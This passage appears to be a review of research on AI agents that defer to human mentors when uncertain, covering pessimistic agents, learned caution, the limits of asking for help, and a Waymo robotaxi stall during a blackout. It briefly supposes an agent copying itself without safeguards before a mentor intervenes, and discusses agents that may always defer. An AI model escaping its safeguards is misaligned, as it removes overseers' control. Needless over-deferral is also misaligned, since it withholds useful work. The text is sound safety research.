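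*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler design with a known rate of learning. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible. It maximises its ordinary average value and defers to a mentor whenever the best value it predicts is −1 or lower. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make it defer. The agent also follows mentors at random times to learn from them, and does so less often over time.

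A larger L protects against more complicated events, but the L needed doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. An event with a 100-bit description needs an L of about 10³⁰, ignoring a constant factor. The proven limit on the number of safety deferrals is proportional to L, so it would also exceed 10³⁰. The actual number could be far smaller, but the proof does not guarantee this.

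### Learning which action is cautious

Both designs specify the fallback in advance. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested in *Learning to Be Cautious* whether an agent could work out for itself which action is cautious. They trained many neural networks, each from a different random starting point, to predict rewards from the same familiar examples. Disagreement among the networks again measures ignorance.

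The algorithm then repeatedly draws N networks, averages the k that give the current policy its lowest value, and shifts the policy toward actions that score higher under this average. As N grows, this approaches CVaR at α = k/N, taken over the agent's own uncertainty rather than over random outcomes. After training, the agent receives unfamiliar inputs and no further rewards.

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent knows the actions only by number. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters. The baseline, which maximises the reward predicted by a single network, asked for help with about 2% of the clothing pictures and 1% of the letters. With k = 1 and N = 20, the cautious agent asked for help with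 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters, but with fewer than 2% of familiar digits. When it guessed at a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as "o" or "s".

Those figures come from computing a separate policy for each picture. When one policy covered all the pictures, the agent with the same setting asked for help with only 29% of the clothing and at most 6% of the letters. In this case, the algorithm selects networks that are pessimistic about the collection as a whole but may be optimistic about a particular picture.

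Two harder versions of the task removed the obvious safe choice. In the first, higher-numbered actions had larger rewards for correct answers and larger penalties for wrong ones, from +1 or −0.22 for action 0 to +10 or −1.22 for action 9. The most cautious agents shifted toward low-numbered actions when the pictures were unfamiliar. In the second, help was only sometimes available, and asking for it when it was unavailable carried a penalty of 1.22. The cautious agents asked for help when it was available and otherwise chose low-numbered actions.

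The last task was a small driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, where hitting one carried a penalty, but in the test they appeared on the road. The baseline-like policies, which used the average of all the sampled networks, drove at nearly full speed, while the more cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

An agent can discover a safe fallback only if it has enough experience to learn that the fallback is safe. In an experiment with 1% of the training digits and some noise in the rewards, extra pessimism did not make the agent ask for help, because it had not yet learned that asking reliably gives a reward. With 10% of the digits, extra pessimism did make it ask.

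These demonstrate the idea well, but the main baseline has no caution, so they do not show that this algorithm beats a simpler penalty for disagreement. The implementation also stores policies in a table and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state.

### The cost and reliability of the mentor

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent with a realistic set of world-models, because it would have to evaluate every plan in far too many models. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), suggested instead using an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. He acknowledged that such shortcuts might lose the safety guarantee. He also doubted that the agent would be useful at a β high enough to make it trustworthy, since a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts. Rohin Shah, who commented on the post,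 noted that the agent might always defer.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that this worry is partly unavoidable. In the hardest cases, any learner whose rate of asking for help fades is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. This result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's because they fix the environment and then consider ever longer runs, whereas Plaut, Zhu and Russell choose the hardest environment for each length of run.

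The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that avoids the problem when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. The proven upper bound on the share of steps spent asking shrinks slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)) after T steps with n-dimensional inputs. Leaving out other factors, the bound after a million steps is 10% when n = 1 but 72% when n = 10.

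Developers could reduce this burden by training a model to imitate the mentor and penalising the agent for departing from that model's behaviour, much as they do with language models. However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the imitating model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. An experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that the problem could arise in practice.

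A mentor can also be wrong. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem covers only events that have never happened before, so once a mentor has caused an accident, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing the same kind of accident. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee also covers repeats, but it weakens each time the accident happens, because the L needed to keep the agent from causing the nth accident grows slightly faster than n. A mentor has an easier job than a supervisor who must veto every dangerous action, since the mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. But the mentor takes over wherever the agent has left off, and by then the agent may already have created a copy of itself without the safeguards. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an unsolved problem. They also note that their agent avoids good unprecedented events along with bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that requires more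 skill than its mentors have.

### When help comes too late

An agent has to notice that it needs help before it makes a mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, then moved the coin. The agent could ask an expert for its next action whenever its choice was uncertain. Asking improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

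Asking at random moments worked better than all five measures of uncertainty about actions, and about as well as a detector of unusual observations. The researchers found signs that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, because the agent could succeed during training by just going right. An agent that does not detect that something is unfamiliar cannot benefit from being pessimistic about it.

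Even a timely request for help may go unanswered. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a light that is out as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. At least three obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

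The theorems limit how often one agent asks for help over a long run, but they do not cover a fleet whose cars all meet the same unfamiliar situation at once. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 150, a request sent after an hour waits half an hour. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross more decisively.

The stalled cars also show that waiting can do harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the same point in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, which examines methods that penalise an agent for changing the world more than a default policy would. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. They consider how to design safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control an open problem, because experts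 can write such policies by hand only in some cases, and the work is slow. A car could pull over while it waits for an answer, but its designers would have to test that manoeuvre in the conditions that trigger it, including a blackout when hundreds of other cars are also trying to pull over.
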